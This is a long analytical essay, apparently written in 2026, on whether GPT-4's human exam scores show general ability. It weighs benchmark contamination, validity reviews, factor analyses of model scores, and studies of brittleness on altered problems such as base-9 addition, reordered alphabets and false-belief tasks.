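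*GPTEval*, a survey of early studies of GPT-4 (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), describes a computer science exam on which GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, just above the average of 23.9 for 200 students. The researchers who wrote it warned that this score did not show an understanding of computer science, because many of the exam's topics were extensively documented online.

The second step is that GPT-4 could have reached its scores through shallow reasoning. This possibility is enough to support the third step, because a score that shallow reasoning could have produced is poor evidence of deep reasoning. It does not show that GPT-4's reasoning was shallow. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the scores do not establish general ability, but leaves open whether GPT-4 has it.

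Steps 4 and 5 fit the bar exam well. GPT-4 ranked much higher on the multiple-choice half than on the written half, which is closer to a lawyer's work. The steps fit the LSAT much less well, because the LSAT tests little knowledge and GPT-4 still did well on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that professionals can use the internet at work but not in an exam. A human candidate in a closed-book exam has no reference books, while the model still has whatever it absorbed from its training text. Some of GPT-4's advantage in knowledge would disappear in an office where everyone can look things up.

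### Assumptions carried over from human testing

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, objects more broadly to using human tests on machines. She told Heaven that researchers have given machines IQ tests since the beginnings of AI, but that a result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". When a person scores well, testers can usually assume that the person has the knowledge or skill being tested and would do well on a similar test. Mitchell argues that people make the same assumptions about machines because they think of machines as human.

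The assumption about skill fails when a test-taker can find the right answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. This was possible with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. One of its items describes a tree that crashes through the roof of a house, and ends either "Now, I have to get it removed" or "Now, I have to get it repaired". The test-taker must decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A person pictures the scene, but a model may be able to answer correctly just from having read about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees.

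*AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a Science News article by Ananya, describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues looked for this shortcut in 2021. They tested RoBERTa, a language model that had scored over 80% on the original test in some cases, on sentences they had changed into nonsense that a person could not be expected to answer. It still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On these rough figures, about a third of the model's lead over guessing came from clues in the wording, and the experiment does not show where the rest came from.

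Mitchell concludes that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability. The name can also hide a change in the task. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, the visual pattern puzzles common in IQ tests, by turning the shapes and colours into numbers. Mitchell thought the study was well done but objected that removing the visual part made the puzzles easier for a program. OpenAI's staff made a similar change to some of GPT-4's exam questions by describing the diagrams in words.

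GPT-3, an older model than GPT-4, did better than a group of undergraduates on some of Webb's analogy tests, and he had written his number puzzles from scratch so that the model could not have seen them. But GPT-3 failed a puzzle that psychologists give to children. The model reads a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles, then has to suggest how to move gumballs between two bowls using objects such as a cardboard tube. It mostly proposed elaborate plans that could not work. It would be very strange for a person to beat undergraduates at analogies and fail this puzzle. These results suggest that GPT-3 had some real ability with new analogies, but that its good scores did not imply the other abilities they would imply in a student.

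### Tests made for machines

One response to Mitchell is to stop using exams written for people and design tests for language models instead. Bean and colleagues reviewed how well researchers had done this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers picked out 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

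| Feature | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes material from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the papers that defined the ability being tested, 47.8% used a contested definition. So researchers often tested models on "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without agreement on what the word meant.

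The review also shows a problem with using human exams to test language models. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. This matters little for human candidates, because someone who can solve the problem can normally handle awkward numbers too. Language models have often handled larger numbers badly, so a model's AIME score does not predict how it would do with them.

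Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths questions, but wanted more clarity from anyone who treats it as a measure of logical reasoning. The same distinction applies to claims based on GPT-4's exam results. A high score in AP Biology is decent evidence that GPT-4 could answer AP Biology questions, but much weaker evidence that it could think like a biologist.

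The review has limits. Forty-six of the papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Finally, its counts measure how many claims about models lack support. Some of those claims may still be true, because a benchmark can be valid even if its makers gave no evidence for it.

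Fodor goes further, arguing that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to general ability. One of his reasons is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers want high scores, so they choose training data and designs that produce them. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained several models on the practice portions of question-answering and reading tests. The models' performance doubled, but training on some benchmarks made them worse at others.

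Another of his reasons is that benchmark makers tend to assume that tasks requiring intelligence in a person also require it in a machine. Computers have beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy! without having general intelligence. This is a good reason to be wary of any single test, but a chess program only plays chess, whereas GPT-4 got good marks in law, biology and economics with the same parameters. Preparation could explain all of those results only if the training data prepared GPT-4 for all of the tests at once, which is possible because the data included a large part of the internet.

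Fodor also discusses GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest, but models scored about the same on both. He infers that models probably answer the questions in a different way from people, and suspects that they rely on superficial rules of thumb. The inference is reasonable, and it matters for exams because it means a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. The suspicion needs further evidence, because a method can work equally well on questions people find easy and hard without being superficial, as a pocket calculator's does when it multiplies short and long numbers.

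He was equally doubtful about FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, because it scores only the final number and not the reasoning behind it. He added that OpenAI had helped to fund the benchmark and held some of the solutions. Scores have risen since he wrote. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, got 97.6% on a corrected version. Fodor could still say that nobody has shown what the score measures, but if rules of thumb can solve nearly all of a set of research-level problems, it is no longer obvious why they should count as superficial, unless the same model fails on related problems that a mathematician would solve.

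### Evidence for a common ability

If benchmark scores reflected only preparation for each test, a model's score on one test would barely help predict its scores on the others. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain a large set of scores.

Suppose that each test-taker has a single general ability, g. If all the scores are on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a person's or model's score on a test is

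score = λ × g + remainder.

A test's loading, λ, is how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The remainder is everything else that affects the scores, such as special knowledge and luck. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that general ability accounts for. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, a law test with a loading of 0.9 and a chemistry test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and general ability would account for 81% of the variation in law scores and 64% in chemistry scores.

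In practice, the researcher knows only the scores and estimates the loadings from the correlations between them. If one hidden quantity, or factor, cannot reproduce the correlations, the researcher adds more. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores across a range of mental tests.

Ilić and Gignac applied the method to language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They began with 3,862 models in March 2024, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and academic knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, both higher than is usual in people.

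The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores more precise and correlations higher. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests will usually correlate more strongly with each other than a broad one. But verbal tests alone correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the narrow choice of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

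An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found more structure in the results of 29 models, none of them GPT-4, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text. Models good at comprehension also tended to be good at reasoning, with a correlation of 0.51. The statistical fit was poor, as one would expect with only 29 models, but a second method that works better with small samples gave much the same three groups.

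Questions from the LSAT, one of the exams in OpenAI's table, did not fit this structure well. They loaded at only 0.46 on the reasoning factor in one analysis and belonged to no factor in the other. Among those models, LSAT scores were a poor guide to performance on the other tasks. That may be because the models were too weak for the questions to distinguish between them, in which case the result would not apply to GPT-4.

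Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, analyzed a newer and larger set of results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was supposed to measure. If the labels were right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often the two reasoning benchmarks did not. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

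This is what one would expect if a single general ability lay behind most of the scores. It also weakens the case for treating a high score on a "reasoning" test as evidence of reasoning in particular, since the same models would probably have come out on top in a test of knowledge. Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method affected the rankings. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by another language model and the rest. Some of the agreement between tests may therefore come from their scoring format.

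The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar idea to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from many results, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, today's best model, scored 167 in Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). These scores are unrelated to IQ, though the numbers look similar. The units are arbitrary, and a score of 100 does not represent the average person.

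### Comparing models with people

The factor studies support a modest version of the second premise. Exam-style tests seem to measure something fairly general in language models, and a model that outscores other models on a dozen of them will probably outscore them on a thirteenth. That is a good reason to take GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 seriously, and to reject the idea that each exam result reflected only a skill specific to that exam.

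They are much weaker evidence that GPT-4 resembled a person. A general factor can exist at any level of ability. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found one in dogs and orangutans, which do not have human-level intelligence. The factor comes from differences between test-takers, so it does not describe how any one of them solves a problem.

Scores in different subjects may also rise together for a different reason in models than in people. A larger network or more training data tends to improve many skills at once. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general ability. Scores in law and chemistry could therefore rise together even if the model had learned the two subjects as separate collections of patterns. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general ability factor reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise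 acquired through training. They say that telling the two apart requires tasks that are new to the model.

A study of models alone also cannot show whether a model is as capable as a person with the same exam score. Suppose that people who score 60 and 80 on a written law exam get the same scores in a trial of practical legal work, while models with those exam scores get 30 and 40 in the trial. Exam and trial scores would correlate perfectly in both groups, and a factor analysis of either group would find a single strong factor. But a model with 80 on the exam would be worse at the practical work than a person with 60. To find out whether GPT-4's exam scores overstated its ability in this way, researchers would have to give people and GPT-4 the same tasks outside the exam.

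## Brittleness: the same problem in a changed form

The third premise of the argument from exam scores is that GPT-4 can still solve a problem after changes such as new names and numbers. Heaven writes that this does not hold for language models, and that a small change to a test can turn an A into an F.

One of his examples is a puzzle about stacking objects. Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to make a stable pile from a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it sensibly suggested laying the laptop flat on the eggs. Melanie Mitchell then asked it to stack a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 proposed sticking the toothpick in the pudding and the marshmallow on the toothpick, then balancing the full glass of water on the marshmallow. Mitchell's objects may be harder to stack, and the example includes no answers from people, so this failure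 may not be as bad as it looks.

### How to measure brittleness

A model is brittle if it loses a lot of accuracy when a problem changes in ways that leave the required reasoning the same. To measure this, researchers can give the original and the altered problems to both a model and a group of people, and compare the losses:

brittleness = (model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score).

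Suppose a model's score falls from 90% to 60% and people's from 85% to 80%. The model lost 30 points and people lost 5, so the brittleness is 25 points. If people had also lost 30 points, the brittleness would be zero, and the scores would probably have fallen because the new problems are harder.

A question about phone charges from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between an equivalent problem and a harder one. A call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. Changing the rates to $0.70 and $0.40 makes an equivalent problem, because the answer becomes $27 but the steps stay the same. *GSM-Symbolic* also includes two harder versions. One adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the cost to $24, and the other also adds a 25% discount on bills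 over $10, which lowers it to $18. Each addition is another chance to make a mistake, so a lower score on these versions would be unsurprising in a model or a schoolchild.

Many altered problems are harder to classify, because they look equivalent but may be more difficult for anyone used to the original. A human comparison group is the best way to find out. Even then, the drop in accuracy is of little use for problems so hard that everyone scores near zero, because those scores can't fall much further.

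### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that language models do fairly well. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten.

In ordinary notation, 27 means two tens and seven ones. In base 9 it means two nines and seven ones. There is no digit 9, and "10" stands for nine. To add 27 and 62 in base 9:

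1. Add the right-hand digits. 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carried 1. 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. Write the carried 1 in front. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. The base-9 numbers 27 and 62 are 25 and 56 in base 10, and they add up to 81, which is 100 in base 9. The familiar answer, 89, is not a valid number in base 9, because base 9 has no digit 9. The method is the same as the one children learn at school, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

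Wu and colleagues tested the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on 1,000 sums in each base. They also asked much easier questions about each changed rule to check whether GPT-4 had understood it. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The table shows some of their results when they told GPT-4 to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
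| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Giving the positions of objects in a room | North and south swap places | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
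| Completing a set in the card game SET | New rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The high scores on the checks mean that GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often failed to apply it. In chess, it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers rotated the compass by 180 degrees instead of swapping only north and south, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in just 9% of rooms.

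But reciting alone doesn't explain the results, either. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answer in the other base differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that repeated remembered base-10 answers would have scored zero. GPT-4 got 38.6% right in base 9, so it must have had some ability to add in that base. The researchers also found that it tended to do better under changed rules on the kinds of problem it did well on under the usual rules. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that ordinary test scores still partly predict how a model will do when the rules change.

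The study had no human participants, so it cannot provide a brittleness score. Wu and colleagues admit that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because sums in it have more digits on average. They suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if rushed, but could manage with enough time. Linguists draw the same distinction between competence, the ability someone has, and performance, what they show under particular conditions. The researchers' guess is reasonable, but most adults have never added in base 9, and many would probably make mistakes in their first few sums.

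But difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. GPT-4 got 74.0% in base 16, which programmers often use, even though a person would have to learn six extra digits for it. It did better in the bases more common in text, which is a reason to suspect familiarity mattered.

GPT-4 also improved quickly when given worked examples. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% with no examples to 48.1% with one, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with 16. The gap between base 9 and base 10 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues emphasise that some of the gap remained and that the improvement was levelling off, but it is at least as notable that 16 examples removed most of it. If someone improved that much, they would seem to be learning an unfamiliar notation, and few people would conclude from their first attempts that they could not add. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step helped less reliably,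 raising accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowering it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%.

### Letter strings in a new alphabet

One of the analogy tests on which GPT-3 had beaten undergraduates, in Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), used letter strings. These are small puzzles such as the following:

a b c d → a b c e
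i j k l → ?

In the first line, the last letter changes from d to e, the next letter of the alphabet. Most people make the same change to i j k l and answer i j k m.

The puzzle also works with the alphabet in a different order. Suppose that the alphabet, in groups of five for easier reading, runs

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

and the puzzle is

b f z t → b f z n
p d i c → ?

In this alphabet, n comes after t, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer p d i d.

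In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave puzzles of this kind to people and models. They made 28 alphabets by moving between 2 and 20 letters, and several more from non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each 14 puzzles. They tried three prompts on the models, including one close to the instructions given to people, and kept the one that worked best.

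On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did worse when the alphabet changed, especially when symbols replaced the letters. Overall, people solved 75.4% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. GPT-3, the oldest of the three models, did slightly better than GPT-4, at 48.8%. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the newer models may be slightly worse at these puzzles because OpenAI later trained them to do more than continue a text.

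The difference was smaller on more complex puzzles, in which the second string also differs in kind from the first, for example by having every letter doubled or running backwards. With one such complication, people solved 35.8% and GPT-4 solved 27.1%. With three, the figures were 26.0% and 19.5%, and the order of the alphabet hardly mattered to either. Both were doing so badly that a new alphabet could not lower their scores much, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that GPT-4 became less brittle as the puzzles got harder. People's scores also fell sharply when a puzzle combined one complication with a symbol alphabet.

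The choice of human group affects these comparisons too. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on Webb's original simple puzzles than the undergraduates in his study had. The same model can therefore beat one group of people on a test and lose to another.

### Number grids and stories

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the number grids that Webb had adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices. A simple grid might have the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 [blank], where the answer is 6. In Webb's version the blank was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random place in some grids and replaced the digits with symbols in others. Each of 301 people solved ten grids of a single kind.

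Lewis and Mitchell also used short stories. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears, tells himself they are probably rotten, and wants to get some to check. He can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver must choose which of two stories about a girl and some records has the same pattern of causes. In Webb's data, GPT-4 had been right on 16 of 18 stories when the correct answer came first but only 11 of 18 when it came second, so Lewis and Mitchell tested the effect of order. They also noticed that the correct story often matched the original almost sentence by sentence, and rewrote it to remove this clue.

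| Change | People | GPT-4 | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids: blank in a random place | 71.5% → 77.1% | 81.0% → 47.7% | about 39 points |
| Grids: symbols instead of digits | 71.5% → 70.4% | 81.0% → 79.2% | about 1 point |
| Stories: correct answer second, not first | 78% → 78% | 100% → 72% | about 28 points |
| Stories: correct answer reworded | 78% → 70% | 86% → 72% | about 5 points |

The result for the moved blank is the best evidence of brittleness in GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 10 points above people when the blank was at the end of the grid and about 29 points below them when it was moved, a change that people did not find difficult. GPT-4 could read at least a simple grid, since it correctly located the blank in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell checked. One possible reason for the drop is that a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which its training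 prepared it to do. Webb's finding that GPT models could match or beat people on these grids depended on where the blank was.

But replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. If GPT-4 had been relying on memorized number sequences, its performance should have dropped sharply. It could evidently find patterns in unfamiliar material, as long as the layout was familiar.

The story results rest on much less data. There were only 18 stories, so the 28-point effect of order comes from five answers. That effect is still fairly convincing because the same bias appeared in Webb's data. The effect of rewording is not convincing, since the difference between GPT-4's drop in accuracy and people's amounts to about two answers out of 36.

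GPT-4 was not asked to write out its reasoning on any of these tests. On the grids it was told to give only the answer, and on the letter strings the researchers cut off its response as soon as it had completed a string. Lewis and Mitchell kept the prompts simple because they were checking Webb's claims about simple prompts. GPT-4 did write an explanation before choosing an answer on the multiple-choice exams, so its performance there may have been less brittle than on these puzzles.

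### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already answered an earlier version of the letter-string criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that puzzles with a reordered alphabet test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting the items in a list. If they are right, GPT-4 could fail these puzzles without being bad at analogies.

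They tested this with a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 that could write and run computer code. In one puzzle, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to make the same change to k w b f, using the reordered alphabet shown above. It wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions and found that the last letter had moved two places, from v past g to m. It then moved f two places, past z to t, and correctly answered k w b t. The researchers had not told it to use code or to pay attention to position.

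With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the people in the study, 99 of whom solved puzzles with steps of one letter and 97 puzzles with steps of two. Judging by the error counts, it got 40 out of 60 right with steps of one and 30 out of 60 with steps of two. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. The results were nearly the same with a second, newly invented alphabet, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the answers. When it was right, it also described the rule correctly. Of its mistakes, 46% followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

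Lewis and Mitchell reply that the puzzles do not require counting. To see which letter comes after t, a solver only has to understand what "next" means and look at the new alphabet, without knowing that b is its sixth letter. They add that the inventors of these puzzles meant to keep arithmetic out of them, so a program that turns letters into numbers and subtracts them is solving a different kind of problem. They point out that code helped less with puzzles about sorting letters or correcting one out of place, where converting letters to numbers is less useful.

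Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument about the need for counting, at least for steps of one letter. When they gave GPT-4 a reordered alphabet and no code, it always named the letter after a given one correctly, and it named the letter before correctly at least 97% of the time. An inability to count is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its failures on the simplest puzzles.

Webb's comparison also changed the prompt. The prompt for GPT-4 without code told it to give only the answer. The prompt for GPT-4 with code left out that instruction, and the model usually wrote out a long chain of thought, so some of the improvement may have come from reasoning in writing. There is some evidence that the code itself mattered. GPT-4 solved only one of ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence in steps of two, and that was the only one in which it had used code to find the size of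 the step.

Even so, Webb and colleagues' experiment with code is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 had no general grasp of these analogies. A system that finds the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, states it correctly and writes a program to apply it has shown the ability the puzzle was supposed to test, even if people solve it differently. GPT-4 could not do this reliably in a single step. The experiment also covers only letter strings, and trouble with counting would not obviously explain why moving the blank in a number grid hurt performance so much.

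The argument from exam scores depends on which version of GPT-4 is meant. An employer would care about the version with the best tools, which did about as well as people on these puzzles. But the exam scores in OpenAI's table indicate how the model handles changed problems only if the version that took the exams could handle them too.

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study: Large language models still lack general reasoning skills* (2025), Lewis says robustness matters in practice because models will regularly be used in circumstances unlike their training data. A model that can solve a problem only with the right prompt or tool is less useful if the user does not know in advance which problems need that help.

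### False beliefs

Another dispute concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, claimed in February 2023 that it might have emerged in GPT-3 as a by-product of learning to predict text. He used false-belief tasks, which psychologists had developed for children. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. GPT-3 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag was full of chocolate, and that she would see popcorn when she opened it.

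In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, made small changes to these stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. In another she cannot read, so the label can't mislead her. The model often still answered as if the label had fooled Sam. These changes should make the story no harder for an adult, and the transparent bag arguably makes it easier, so the failures are hard to excuse even without a human comparison group.

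Ullman argues that researchers should start from a sceptical position, and that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". He has a point. If a child passed a dozen of these tasks and then said that Sam believed a clear bag of popcorn was full of chocolate, one would wonder how the child had passed the others. But a strange mistake may also come from a weakness other than an inability to track beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. It concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still be able to keep track of beliefs. As in the dispute over counting, the altered problem contains an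 extra step that people hardly notice.

Ullman's examples are also weak evidence about GPT-4, because they show failures by GPT-3.5, from the generation before it, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Kosinski later tested GPT-4 on 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written them by hand, so the model could not have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. The same review mentions another study in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

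This is a clear improvement on the older models. It also shows how strange GPT-4's abilities look by human standards, since a model that could pass the bar exam did about as well on Kosinski's tasks as a child in the first years of school.

### School arithmetic with new numbers and useless facts

GPT-4's score had not dropped on GSM1k, the set of newly written school arithmetic problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o but not the original GPT-4.

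The models' scores varied from one version of the questions to another. The best and worst scores of a small Google model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini were about 15 points apart. Changing the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers. Most models also did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set, although for GPT-4o the difference was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models are matching questions to similar ones in their training data, and say that one would not expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

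Chance could explain most of the variation. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. The standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. Among 50 such scores, the highest and the lowest will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 18 points. The real figure should be somewhat lower, because some questions are so easy that a model nearly always gets them right. Gaps of 12 or 15 points are therefore about what one would expect from any test-taker who makes occasional mistakes. A schoolchild who understood the mathematics but sometimes slipped would show the same variation, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any schoolchildren.

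The lower scores on altered questions are more interesting. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range, and chance should not favour the originals so consistently. But the 21 results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those had slightly easier numbers than the altered ones, nearly every model would do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing numbers close to the original range and checking that the models could handle the arithmetic. Some contamination is plausible, especially in the smaller models with larger drops. The lower scores are weak evidence for the broader claim that language models cannot reason.

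Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. They added a statement to each problem that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted them and answered 185. Every model tested did much worse on problems like this, and one small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the added statement did not generally help, although a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

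These drops are too large to be due to chance, but without a human comparison group it is unclear how much of them is due to brittleness. Schoolbook problems rarely include useless facts, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis matter and guess that Oliver threw them away. Some schoolchildren would probably make the same mistake. For the argument about replacing people, though, this weakness is more serious than trouble with base 9, because most real work involves ignoring information that doesn't matter.

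### Reasoning models

One of the models that miscounted the kiwis, o1-mini, was among the first reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's stronger o1-preview also did significantly worse when problems included irrelevant facts. So this kind of brittleness persisted after GPT-4, through at least the first generation of reasoning models. But when only names and numbers were changed, the drop was already negligible in GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

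Other kinds of altered problem have no such comparison. Wu and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2023. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work, but they tested two later snapshots of GPT-4 on the grids and stories, and neither was more accurate than the June 2023 snapshot. These results are therefore good evidence about GPT-4 but may not describe the models on sale in 2026.

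There are reasons to expect smaller drops in newer models on these puzzles. GPT-4 did much better in base 9 after a few worked examples, and much better with reordered alphabets when it could write out its reasoning and run code. Reasoning models write out their reasoning by default. GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, also seems unlikely to struggle to add 27 and 62 in base 9. If it is still brittle, the drops are more likely to appear on problems near the limit of what it can do. To check, researchers would need altered versions of research-level problems and mathematicians willing to solve both the original and altered versions for comparison.

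## Pattern matching and reasoning

GPT-4 solved some altered problems but did much worse on many of them than on the originals. Sceptics often attribute this to pattern matching, meaning that GPT-4 relied on similarity to examples in its training data rather than a procedure that would also work on dissimilar problems. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a version of this view using what became its best-known term, "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together based on how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

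### From recall to procedure

"Pattern matching" is a loose term, because several ways of answering lie between repeating a memorised line and working out the answer. The table shows how four of them would handle 226 − 68 = 158, an example from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | How it gets an answer | Behaviour to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Finds this exact sum in memory | Fails on any sum it has not met, however easy |
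| Matching to similar cases | Remembers 227 − 68 = 159 and copies or adjusts the answer | Wrong answers are often right answers to a better-known problem |
| Rules of thumb | Combines clues, such as that the answer is between 150 and 180 and ends in 8 | Solves many new sums, and wrong answers are partly right |
| General procedure | Subtracts digit by digit and borrows where necessary | Rare numbers are as easy as common ones, and longer sums add only the errors of their extra steps |

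All four methods can produce 158, so one correct answer doesn't show which method a model used. Researchers have to look at which problems it gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. They can also test it on larger problems. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and a large network could conceivably memorise the result for each. For ten-digit numbers there are about 81 billion billion pairs, so a model that handles those reliably must be doing something other than recalling memorised results.

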